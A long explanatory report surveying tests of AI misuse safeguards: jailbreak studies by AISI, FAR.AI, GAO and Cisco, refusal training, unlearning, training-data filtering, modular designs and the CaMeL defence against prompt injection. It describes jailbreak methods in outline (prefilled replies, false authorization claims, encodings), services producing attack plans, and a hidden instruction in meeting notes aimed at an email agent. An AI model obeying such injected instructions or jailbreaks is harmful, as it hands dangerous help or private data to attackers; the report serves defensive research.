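Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks on the older filters affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right. It got 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, which is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. An attacker who relied on the second jailbreak for technical advice would get many wrong answers and might not know which ones were wrong.

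A filter that fails can still protect people if it forces attackers to use jailbreaks that make the model's answers worse, but this effect shrinks as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and five sets of biology and other science questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its score on average. The strongest, Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

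One reason is that stronger models are better at decoding. Most of the jailbreaks used some kind of code, and in the conversations that Zhu and colleagues checked, Opus 4.5 could read codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. The loss was larger on questions that needed reasoning than on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, the loss averaged 40%, so a jailbreak may still hinder complicated work.

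Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current filters, so the average is a poor guide to the ones that matter most. AISI's automated attack does get past them, and it lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers should not rely on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe to release. They studied only Claude models and harmless questions, but the trend is clear enough to support that advice.

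### What the tests leave out

All these results concern weapons of mass destruction, where a strict filter is unusually practical because few people have a legitimate need for detailed instructions and Anthropic can exempt some of those who do. Hacking is harder to filter because defenders and attackers often need the same help, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. A filter that performs well on nerve agents may therefore do much worse on hacking.

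Anthropic also ran most of the tests. It recruited the attackers, chose the questions and set the standard for success, and its own models graded the answers. The grading had faults in both directions. In the first bounty programme, many of the better-scoring reports had rephrased the questions as innocent ones or drawn out very long answers that earned points for their length, so the scores probably overstated the harm. In the public challenge, the grader sometimes refused to grade an answer. Anthropic gave outsiders some access by having CAISI and AISI test several versions of the filters before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Its decision to publish the footnote about universal jailbreaks also suggests that it wanted more than good publicity. But nobody has independently repeated the comparison of the four designs.

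Testing a classifier also doesn't test the software that connects it to the product. During the first bounty programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because a programming error let the user receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had caught the harmful answer. Cunningham and colleagues list reliable infrastructure among the project's lessons, because a fault there can be as effective as a jailbreak.

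From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) draws the details from the company's own risk report. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the records of what they would have caught. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that hired them could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

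When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had a model search all 133 million exchanges for harmful biology. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own staff or from deliberate red-teaming. The gap seems to have caused little harm. But a person who got a job with one of these contractors during those eleven months would not have had to bypass the filters, which red-teamers were spending thousands of hours on at the time.

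## Tests of public AI systems by governments and outside researchers

Government testers and independent researchers have attacked models from several companies, which allows comparisons that Anthropic's tests of its own filters can't provide. The outside testers' results seem to conflict. AISI has broken every system it has tested, while FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, found no reliable jailbreak for two of the four leading models it compared in July 2026.

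### Measuring safeguards in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works with the companies whose models it attacks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the universal jailbreaks its testers found reliably produced forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI measures a model's robustness by how long an expert needs to find such an attack. In its best-known comparison, which tested two models released six months apart for biological misuse, the expert needed 10 minutes for one and just over 7 hours for the other, a 40-fold difference. The 10-minute test was broken with a publicly known attack, whereas the expert had to invent one for the other model, so only the 7 hours include the work of devising the attack. The need to invent an attack matters to real attackers too,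 and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours.

AISI does not name the two models, and two tests are too few to establish a trend. Results from 2026 don't show a steady rise. CNAS reported that AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5 in April, slightly less than for the later model in the earlier pair. But Anthropic says AISI was among the teams that failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before its release.

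The testers' access also affects these figures. CyberScoop reports that government red-teamers working with Anthropic found a universal jailbreak so severe that the company rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them. Anthropic concluded that deeper access could help testers find more sophisticated flaws. An equally skilled outsider would probably need more time to find the same flaws.

Protection also varies with the request. AISI found it much easier to jailbreak models on subjects other than biology, partly because some companies' filters cover only one kind of misuse. Even on protected subjects, models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models were about as easy to jailbreak as the worst-defended hosted models.

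More capable models were not clearly harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks saved from a public competition. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks robustness depends mainly on how much work a company puts into its defences. Capability can even help attackers, who can use a language or code that the model can process but a weaker filter can't. Gemini 4 Argon's much better resistance in Google DeepMind's later test is compatible with AISI's finding, since a company can improve a model's abilities and its defences at the same time.

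### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness in dollars. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and internet forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers ran all 1,500 attacks against Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

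The tests covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight harmful requests per subject. If the attack worked on at least half, FAR.AI tried it on another 24, and if it again worked on at least half, on the full set of 72. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one subject. The attacks were fixed in advance. Some included a follow-up message, but none changed in response to the model's replies.

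The table shows the results. The last column leaves out biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average spending per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding one, by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
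| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The headline prices of $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so FAR.AI also estimated the cost for someone who tests each attack on a few requests, drops the weak ones, checks the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first success. This estimate accounts for many of the successful attacks being near-duplicates.

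By the second measure, Gemini costs more than $300 in every subject, so the claim that both models broke for under $300 depends on which measure is used. The measures also differ on Grok's weakest subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, lists hacking as the cheapest at $24, but by the second measure it is the most expensive, at $206. Both measures rank the models in the same order, however, and Grok and Gemini are cheap to break by either.

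Neither price includes the attacker's time, the cost of developing FAR.AI's tools, or the risk of losing an account. Timm and colleagues say that for people without those tools, the figures are useful for comparing models but are not actual prices. Skill also made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones.

### What it means that two models held

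Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in the sense that none of the 1,500 attacks worked on 75% of the requests in any subject. If a share p of all possible combinations were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be

(1 − p)^1000.

This falls below 5% when p is above about 0.3%, so the test makes it unlikely that more than 0.3% of combinations work. But the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of those would be more than 300,000 jailbreaks.

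FAR.AI says it is 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for either model, if one exists. That claim is too strong, because the calculation gives a lower limit only on the average cost of searching this collection at random. A lucky attacker could spend less, and a skilled one wouldn't search at random.

The researchers also left out adaptive attacks, which are too expensive to run across so many requests. One of these was AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which had already defeated Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters. The leaderboard is therefore a large static test, and FAR.AI describes it as a minimum standard that a secure model should easily meet.

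An attack that worked on 70% of requests would not count as universal either, although it could be very useful to a criminal. Some evidence suggests that the two companies' models did not have many such partial failures. FAR.AI's staff read 100 randomly chosen attempts on each of two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no successful jailbreaks. They also found that the automatic graders missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall, mostly on Gemini and an earlier version of Grok, so the counts for the weaker models are probably too low.

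### Why biology was harder

The leaderboard also provides some evidence about filters. FAR.AI sent each model the same harmful requests without a jailbreak and recorded how many the service rejected before the model began to answer. Gemini's service rejected 97 to 100% of the biology requests, depending on the set of questions, but no more than 3% in any other subject. Grok's service rejected 81 to 83% of the biology requests, 39% of the chemistry requests and no more than about 8% in any other subject. For both models, biology had the most blocking and was the only subject without a universal jailbreak.

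This comparison is useful because the model and the attacks were the same in every subject. It suggests that an added filter can make a vulnerable model fairly robust, at least against fixed attacks. The companies may also have trained their models more heavily to refuse biology requests than requests in other subjects, which would explain part of the difference.

Another possible explanation is poor grading. The graders missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology, more than in any other subject. At that rate, even an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, because the graders found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, the previous version, and none on Grok 4.5.

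The two models that resisted the attacks seem to have relied on different protections. Anthropic's service rejected all 360 requests before Fable 5 began to answer. OpenAI's service rejected most requests about biology and hacking, but no more than 20% of those in the other subjects. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a harmful answer to only one of the 360 requests when FAR.AI repeated each one ten times. In chemistry, for example, Sol's own refusals or later checks must have prevented nearly all the harmful answers. By comparison, simple repetition led Grok 4.5 to give harmful answers to 15 requests.

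FAR.AI scored only harmful requests, so a company could do well on the leaderboard by having its model refuse whole subjects. In July, Fable 5 still refused nearly all biology requests.

### Covert tests for Congress

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to get attack plans from the most widely used AI services (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) without telling the companies beforehand. They used two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two services to each. GAO released the results on November 18 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), without saying which service had produced which plan.

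Safeguards on all four services responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. GAO's staff got around them with common techniques and obtained a plan from each service in less than 12 hours. They called a plan viable if they could verify that its information was "sufficient to plan and execute an attack". ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they checked this by doing their own research, carrying out surveillance and interviewing experts, including a bomb squad commander.

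GAO verified only the parts of the plans that it could check safely, so "viable" is an expert judgement, and nobody demonstrated that the plans would work. But GAO checked more than FAR.AI, whose graders looked for specific and relevant detail without verifying that it was correct.

The information in the plans was not new. GAO says the services helped by assembling it within hours instead of weeks or months. That could matter a great deal to someone with little patience or skill, but to measure the time saved, GAO would have to compare the services' users with people doing the same work without AI. GAO ran its test only once on each service.

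Four successes in four runs still provide some evidence about reliability. If each run had the same chance of success and that chance were below 47%, four successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. A run lasted hours and could include many failed requests, so the chance of success per run is the chance that a determined person eventually gets a plan. Most individual requests may still have failed.

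According to ABC News, the companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, use several layers of protection and have improved their models and safeguards since the spring. There is reason to believe they have made improvements, because the two models that did best on FAR.AI's leaderboard, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came out after GAO finished testing. GAO would have to repeat its tests to learn whether the same techniques still work.

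GAO's scenarios may also be harder to defend against than FAR.AI's, because much of what goes into planning a conventional attack is harmless in other contexts. Gunmen in Florida and Canada have already used AI to plan mass shootings, according to authorities cited by ABC News.

### Why one model can both hold and fail

Cisco's July 2026 test on biological weapons seems to contradict FAR.AI's most directly, since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology. But the 88% success rate that Constantin reported was Cisco's highest, not its average. In a conversation of several turns, an attacker can also respond to the model's answers, which FAR.AI's fixed attacks could not do.

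The table compares the four sets of tests.

| Tester | Attackers | Effort | Kind of harm | Standard of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AISI** | Experts working with the developers | 10 minutes to over 7 hours in the published comparison | Several kinds, with the published comparison on biology | One attack that works across many requests, with accurate answers | Every system failed |
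| **FAR.AI** | A program and one red-teamer, using fixed attacks | 1,500 attacks per model | Weapons of mass destruction, explosives and hacking | One attack that works on 75% of requests in a subject | Two models failed and two held |
| **GAO** | Investigators using common techniques | Under 12 hours per service | Bombing and an attack on the electrical grid | One plan that GAO judged viable | All four services failed |
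| **Cisco** | Professional researchers | Up to five turns of conversation | Biological weapons | Getting past the safeguards | Success rates of up to 88% |

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 about two months after AISI had broken its safeguards, and none of the 1,500 attacks was universal. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in the meantime. Even if it hadn't, the testing method could explain the different results, because AISI's experts could study the model's responses and design an attack for it.

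FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking Sol, the next model in the series after GPT-5.5, at $14,200. If an expert charges $200 an hour, the six hours that AISI spent on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200, less than a tenth as much. Sol may be harder for experts to break than GPT-5.5 was, but a random search can't show by how much.

Both measures can also leave out work that an attacker does only once, such as the months AISI spent developing Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The effort a jailbreak takes therefore depends on whether the attacker has to invent the method, already knows how to use it, or can copy the result from someone else.

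The results also depend on what counts as success. GAO needed one plan from each service and could keep rewording its requests until it had one. FAR.AI required a single attack that worked on most of 72 different requests. A model could easily pass FAR.AI's test and fail GAO's. GAO's standard is more relevant to a company worried about one person planning one attack, while FAR.AI's is more relevant to a jailbreak that many people might share or a long project that needs many answers.

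### The weakest model available

An attacker who fails with one model can try another, as Talos's Spanish-speaking attacker did. Timm and colleagues argue that all leading models therefore need strong protections. Their own preparations support this, since they used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, to help write the harmful requests and to produce the sample answers they based their grading on. Detailed answers were therefore available from another model before the test began, although nobody had established that they were accurate.

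This argument applies best to help that many models can give. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still keep attackers from using abilities that weaker models do not yet have. This delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", gives defenders time to prepare. It is temporary because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly. AISI cites outside estimates that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025.

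## Safety inside the model: trained refusals and knowledge left out of training

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the developer's filters and account checks, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Developers can train a model not to use what it knows about a dangerous subject, or they can keep the subject out of its training data.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals

In May 2026 FAR.AI tested whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, would refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every plain request, but that three jailbreaks each succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every subject.

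One of the three was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Another relied on a false claim of special authorization and took 45 minutes to develop. The last took 150 minutes and used a feature of DeepSeek's developer access that lets customers write the beginning of the model's reply. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, so there was almost no jailbreak tax.

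Struppek and colleagues describe the attackers as low-skill. That is fair for the copied jailbreak, but professionals developed the other two, and a beginner might have needed much longer.

DeepSeek's models had already done badly in early 2025, when researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1 and all 50 worked, according to Fortune (2025). Other companies' models have resisted jailbreaks much better, including GPT-5.6 Sol in FAR.AI's later tests, so DeepSeek's results are better evidence about DeepSeek than about refusal training in general.

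Better refusals would not secure an open-weight model because, as *Illusory Safety* (2025) notes, people with the weights can remove its refusals by training it further. The developer also cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on DeepSeek-V4-Pro today will work on those copies indefinitely.

### Deleting knowledge after training

Researchers have also tried to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. One widely used method, RMU, retrains the model so that text about the unwanted subject produces close to random activations, while other text produces the usual ones. The model then does badly on tests of that subject and about as well as before on other tests.

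The effect of unlearning often doesn't last. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied RMU to the model Intern-S2, then gave it standard further training on 250 million tokens. RMU had cut the model's score on a test of hazardous biology to 37.4%, but the further training raised it to 82.0%. A copy given the same training without unlearning scored 84.5%.

An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) helps to rule out the possibility that the model learned the subject again. The researchers trained two kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The first kind had already learned about hazardous biology and then gone through Circuit Breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on a chosen subject. The second kind had never been trained on much text about the subject. Circuit Breaking soon stopped working and the first kind's knowledge reappeared,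 but the second kind's scores didn't change. The articles therefore can't have supplied the knowledge, which must have been in the first kind of model all along.

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its training data

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained a series of models from scratch on different data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The study focused on the models whose training data contained little about hazardous biology. For safety, the researchers used WMDP, a public set of questions about related but fairly harmless biology, and the research papers that came with it, instead of testing real weapons knowledge.

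The filter had two stages. A language model first listed technical terms from the WMDP papers that rarely appear in ordinary text. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those that seemed to be about the hazardous subject. It was trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, including lectures, exams and news articles as well as papers, because dangerous information can turn up in any of these.

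The researchers also tried a cruder version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. They replaced the removed text with other permitted text so that every model trained on the same amount. The two-stage filter added 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

The table compares the results. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers gave the model all four answers together. In the completion test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

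| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, completion | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| **Word list only** | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| **Word list, with the classifier added in the final phase** | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| **Word list and classifier throughout** | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

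Filtering did little or no harm to general ability. Nearly all of the apparent gain in the third row came from a single reading test, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering makes models better.

The filtered models scored no better than guessing on the completion test, but on multiple choice they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the models were using clues in the answers. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP test, and although the researchers removed the questions that were easiest to guess, some clues may have remained. The unfiltered model was also weak, so there was little knowledge for filtering to keep out. The study shows that filtering can keep a small model from learning a subject, but not how much a leading model would still learn.

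### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models improved, but in an online summary O'Brien says they stayed "well below" the unfiltered model. The paper reports that filtering outperformed safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten.

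That is a large relative improvement, but 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of the models' original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such run would cost about $50. They say the safeguard could be reversed for less than $100. That claim goes further than the original results, because the run did not fully restore the missing knowledge. Still, O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more steps would cost very little.

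They expect the data to be the main obstacle. Creating the WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000, and material about real weapons would probably be harder to collect. But nobody has measured how good the material would have to be, so their expectation is a reasonable guess.

Sometimes the missing data is easy to get. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and their developers often leave out viral proteins so that the models can't help design dangerous viruses. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins, and these became worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good as before at predicting others. Further training on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored nearly all the lost ability for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. It cost less in the smaller models,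 so filtering might be harder to undo in much larger ones.

### Removing words instead of documents

Two follow-ups have tried to make filtering more thorough. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. A document filter has to keep or discard an entire news story about Syria even if only two sentences are about a parasite. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

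The technique worked better in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model with words removed from its training text predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The model trained without the removed words also scored close to guessing on two medical exams. Restoring its ability to predict medical text took 13 times as much further training as undoing RMU did. Reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage over unlearning than *Deep Ignorance* reported.

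Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a step that works against learning. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to reduce its prediction error, L. In simplified form, each step is

θ ← θ − η∇L,

where ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η sets the size of the step. After every 50 of these steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one in the opposite direction on the medical documents they had filtered out:

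θ ← θ + cη∇L_medical.

This makes the model worse at medical text. The constant c, set to 3 or 5, makes the step larger than usual. The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model then had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Word filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with DETER |
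|---|---|---|---|---|
| **113 million** | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| **224 million** | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| **521 million** | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| **1.03 billion** | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the largest size, DETER made the model about 20 times as hard to retrain as document filtering alone did, with almost no effect on its predictions of general text. But retraining it took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of its training data, so an attacker could still reverse the protection easily.

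These figures are far below the 305 million tokens that the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood, partly because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which takes little training text, but it needs the facts to answer specific questions. Question answering is closer to what an attacker wants, so the token counts in the table probably understate how much protection filtering gives. The two studies also differed in their subjects and models.

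### What the large developers have tried

Anthropic had tested filtering on its own models in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models, one with that text and one without. The filtered model scored 30.8% on WMDP questions, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered one. Guessing would score 25%, so the filtered model kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, which Anthropic describes as a 33% reduction. It wasn't significantly worse at anything else the researchers tested. They did not try to retrain the filtered model.

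The classifier that scored best on artificial test documents used a much larger model, but adding it as a second check on what to remove from the training data made the filtered model slightly better at the weapons questions, when the aim was to make it worse. Chen and colleagues think real web pages may differ too much from the test documents.

OpenAI filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, according to the model card quoted in Fortune (2025). To find out what an attacker could make of the models, OpenAI's Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and let it browse the web for the biology tasks. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI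 model of the time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the larger model did not reach the danger level the company classes as "High".

This test is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because OpenAI used its own advanced training tools and trained the model towards the abilities an attacker would want. But it can't show whether filtering helped, because the published results don't include an unfiltered version of gpt-oss given the same training. The model may just have been too weak to be dangerous.

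### Dangerous material in the prompt

A model that has not learned a subject can still answer questions about it using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of hazardous biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding Circuit Breaking made them much worse at using the summary, but all the defences failed when the researchers combined further training with the summaries.

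O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. This argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for an agent that can find and combine dozens of papers, since the chatbots in GAO's test helped by quickly assembling scattered information.

For a hosted model, the same weakness could be useful. A company could train a model without the dangerous material and let it look things up in a restricted library when a vetted scientist is using it. The company would then have to control access to the library but would not need to judge every prompt.

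### Knowledge with good and bad uses

Much of what a weapon maker needs to know is also useful to doctors, vaccine researchers or network engineers. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered medicine out of their largest model's training data, its error on biology questions rose by about a third as much as its error on medical questions, while its error on general questions hardly changed. Specialists in a neighbouring subject such as biology would be among the people most likely to notice the damage.

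A developer could train one model with the sensitive knowledge and another without it, but that would double the cost. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a cheaper way. The researchers, who include two from Anthropic, added small modules to a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Text about virology always updates the virology module and only sometimes the shared core, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. The output of each modified layer is

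core + m₁ × module₁ + m₂ × module₂ + m₃ × module₃ + m₄ × module₄,

where each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. A company could turn on virology for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. For an open-weight release, it would have to delete the module from the files, because users could otherwise switch it back on.

With a module switched off, the model performed much like one whose developers had filtered that subject out of the training data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It also resisted retraining better than a model that had been trained to forget the subject, though the retraining attack used only about half a million tokens. Training one modular model took a fifth as much compute as training the five separate models it replaced.

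*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* tested a related design for models made up of many sub-networks, called "experts", only a few of which process each token. The design steers the hazardous knowledge into certain experts, then deletes those experts before delivery. After the same further training that brought the unlearned Intern-S2 back to 82.0%, this version scored 55.0%. It had lost much more of the knowledge, but still scored more than twice what guessing would.

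Modules may also be less affected by labelling mistakes, which are a problem for any filter that sorts billions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some biology articles were mislabelled, sending the knowledge to designated parts of the model removed more of it than filtering did. This is probably because those parts were already specialising in biology, so the mislabelled articles mostly changed them rather than the rest of the model.

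*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps the dangerous knowledge in the model but trains the model to answer only when a special marker appears at the start of its reply. Only the company's servers can put the marker there. If a user pastes it into a prompt, the model refuses. This could work for a hosted service, though its developers recommend it only as one layer among several. It would not protect an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can also control the start of the reply.

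### Working out what training left out

A reader of O'Brien's online summary raised the more basic objection that a sufficiently capable model might use general physics and chemistry to work out how to make a weapon, since somebody had to invent every existing one. Preventing that would mean removing those subjects from training as well, or making the model worse at reasoning.

The available experiments give this objection only limited support. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as both grew. If larger models were making up for the missing data, the gap should have shrunk. However, Maiwald and colleagues also trained their largest filtered protein model further on permitted, non-viral data, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's initial performance on one viral task. The same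 training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained.

None of these models had more than 5 billion parameters, and none of the tests gave a model much opportunity to reason out an answer. Leading models are far larger and can work on a problem for hours. The trend in small models is encouraging, but it can't resolve an objection about what much more capable models could discover.

### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

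"Safety inside the model" can therefore mean either that a model has dangerous knowledge but doesn't use it, or that it lacks most of that knowledge. Refusal training and unlearning usually lead to the first result, while data filtering and deleting a module lead to the second.

Suppressed knowledge is easier to recover than knowledge left out of training because the attacker doesn't have to supply any of it. A jailbreak copied from social media was enough for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and ordinary Wikipedia articles were enough to undo Circuit Breaking. If the knowledge is absent, the attacker has to find the missing material and either put it in the prompt or train the model on it. Both take little computing, so the protection depends on how hard the material is to get. Filtering training data is therefore promising for specialised weapons knowledge but weak for viral protein sequences that anyone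 can download.

Suppression has worked better in hosted models, because users can't retrain them. The best refusals have withstood many fixed attacks, though some experts have got past them. A company can also combine refusal training with data filtering. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model whose training data had individual words removed learned this better than the unfiltered model did. It refused medical questions twice as often, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model whose training data had whole documents removed learned it badly and refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

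Filtering training data is also more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on it. They suggest that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request, so there is no small set of documents to remove. The same is true of an agent that forwards someone's private email to a thief, which requires only the ability to send email.

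## Limiting what an AI agent is able to do

An email assistant has to be able to send email, so its developer can't remove that ability the way a developer can leave virology out of a model's training data. But the developer can control which messages the assistant may send and to whom. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced at Google DeepMind in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

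### Why agents follow a stranger's instructions

A language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of a stranger's email as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to treat some of the words as commands and the rest as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that natural language lacks a grammar like SQL's, which lets a database keep the two apart. Models also learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

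A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction gives a bad answer, but an agent with permissions can delete records or transfer money. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, therefore call prompt injection in agents "an authorization problem, not a content problem". Filters that try to recognise injected text have mostly failed against attackers who adapt.

The crudest way to limit an agent is to take away some of its tools. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a defence that limits an agent to the tools it seems to need for the task. On a set of banking tasks, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time without the defence and never with it, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. CaMeL is meant to provide the same security without taking away the agent's tools.

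### One email, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's title are in the meeting notes. Other people can edit the notes, and one of them has hidden an instruction there. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) discusses this request from CaMeL's designers.

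A "privileged" model starts by writing a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. It receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the notes. In simplified form, the plan is:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
title    = read(notes, "title of the document Bob wants")
address  = read(notes, "Bob's email address")
document = fetch(title)
send(document, to=address)
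```

An ordinary program, the interpreter, then carries out the plan line by line. For the two "read" lines, it calls a "quarantined" model, which reads the notes and returns a title or an address but has no tools. The privileged model never receives these results, since its plan refers to them only by name.

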